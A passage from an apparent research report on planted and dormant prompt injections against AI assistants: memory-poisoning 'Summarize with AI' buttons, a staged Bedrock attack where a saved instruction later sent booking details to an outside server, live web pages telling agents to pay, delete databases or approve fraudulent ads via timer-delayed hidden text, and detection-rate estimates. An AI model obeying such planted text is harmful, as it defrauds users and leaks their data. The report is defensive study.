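| Unit 42, 2025 | Researchers built the attack themselves | One test assistant | Yes, it acted in a later session | Only in the test |
| Unit 42, 2026 | Detections on live web pages | 12 numbered cases and an ad-review case | Apparently not, the instructions were for immediate use | No confirmed success against ad checkers |

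Microsoft's cases are the closest to dormant text in ordinary use. When a user clicked a "Summarize with AI" button, the assistant received a prewritten request that included an instruction to save a promotional claim immediately. The saved claim could then bias later recommendations, so it resembles a corrupted fact or a standing preference more than an instruction waiting for a trigger. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, including one security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to websites.

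Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories, not how many succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief choosing the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. Its suggested log searches look for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted", so they would miss requests worded differently.

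Unit 42's 2025 article describes an attack that its own researchers staged. They built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock with Bedrock's protective filter switched off. A web page planted an instruction in the summary that the software saved at the end of the chat. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and also sent the details to an outside server. Amazon replied that its filter for prompt attacks is effective. The article gives no success rate.

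Unit 42's March 2026 report covers live websites whose pages contained instructions to approve a fraudulent advertisement, make payments, delete databases or produce nonsense. The most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%, but Unit 42 doesn't give the totals behind these shares. It rated severity by what the attacker wanted, not by what happened. The ad-review page used a timer so that its hidden text would appear after an initial scan had finished. The browser ran this timer from the page's code, so the AI system didn't have to recognise a condition.

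Other companies have also found prompt injections on the web. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten payloads meant to commit fraud, destroy data or steal access keys. The magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler found, including a payment scam posing as software documentation.

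None of these reports contains a confirmed case of planted text that waited for a date and then acted in ordinary use. A general news search covering the period to December 2026 also found none, but it didn't target date triggers and could have missed one. Microsoft's June post gives a hypothetical example in which hidden text in a shared document takes effect days later. The example draws on flaws that security researchers reported to the company, as with the demonstrations against Gemini and ChatGPT.

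### Why few sightings don't mean few planted texts

How much planted text people find depends on where they look as well as on how much exists. Google's study used 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month but focused on static websites and left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A web crawl also can't reach a private mailbox, an assistant's memory or a company's skill files.

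Let $N$ be the number of dormant texts in existence, $c$ the share in places that researchers search, $r$ the share that their detectors recognise, and $p$ the share of finds that they publish. The expected number of published sightings is

$N \times c \times r \times p$

Suppose that $c$ is 2% and $p$ is 10%, both invented figures, and that $r$ is 16.5%, Prompt Guard 2's recall on dormant instructions at its default threshold. Then $c \times r \times p$ is 0.00033, so if 1,000 dormant texts existed, the expected number of published sightings would be 0.33. Even with 9,000 texts, the chance of no published sightings would be about 5%, assuming independent finds.

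Incidents don't reliably reveal the instructions that searches miss. A dormant instruction causes no damage to investigate, and if one later sends a payment to a thief's account, the payment may be recorded as ordinary invoice fraud. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences. Some of the attacks looked like normal behaviour until late in the sequence, so checks of individual steps could miss them until then.

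Counts of planted text can also be too high, because they may include jokes, researchers' tests and quoted examples. Unit 42's article opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses, and a crude search for instructions to AI systems would count that note too.

A better estimate would come from a random sample of entries from many companies' stores, with test entries added to measure the search's recall. If reviewers examined 10,000 real entries with 88% recall and found nothing, the share of planted entries would probably be below 0.034%, or about one in 2,900. None of the reports on ordinary use sampled assistants' stores this way.
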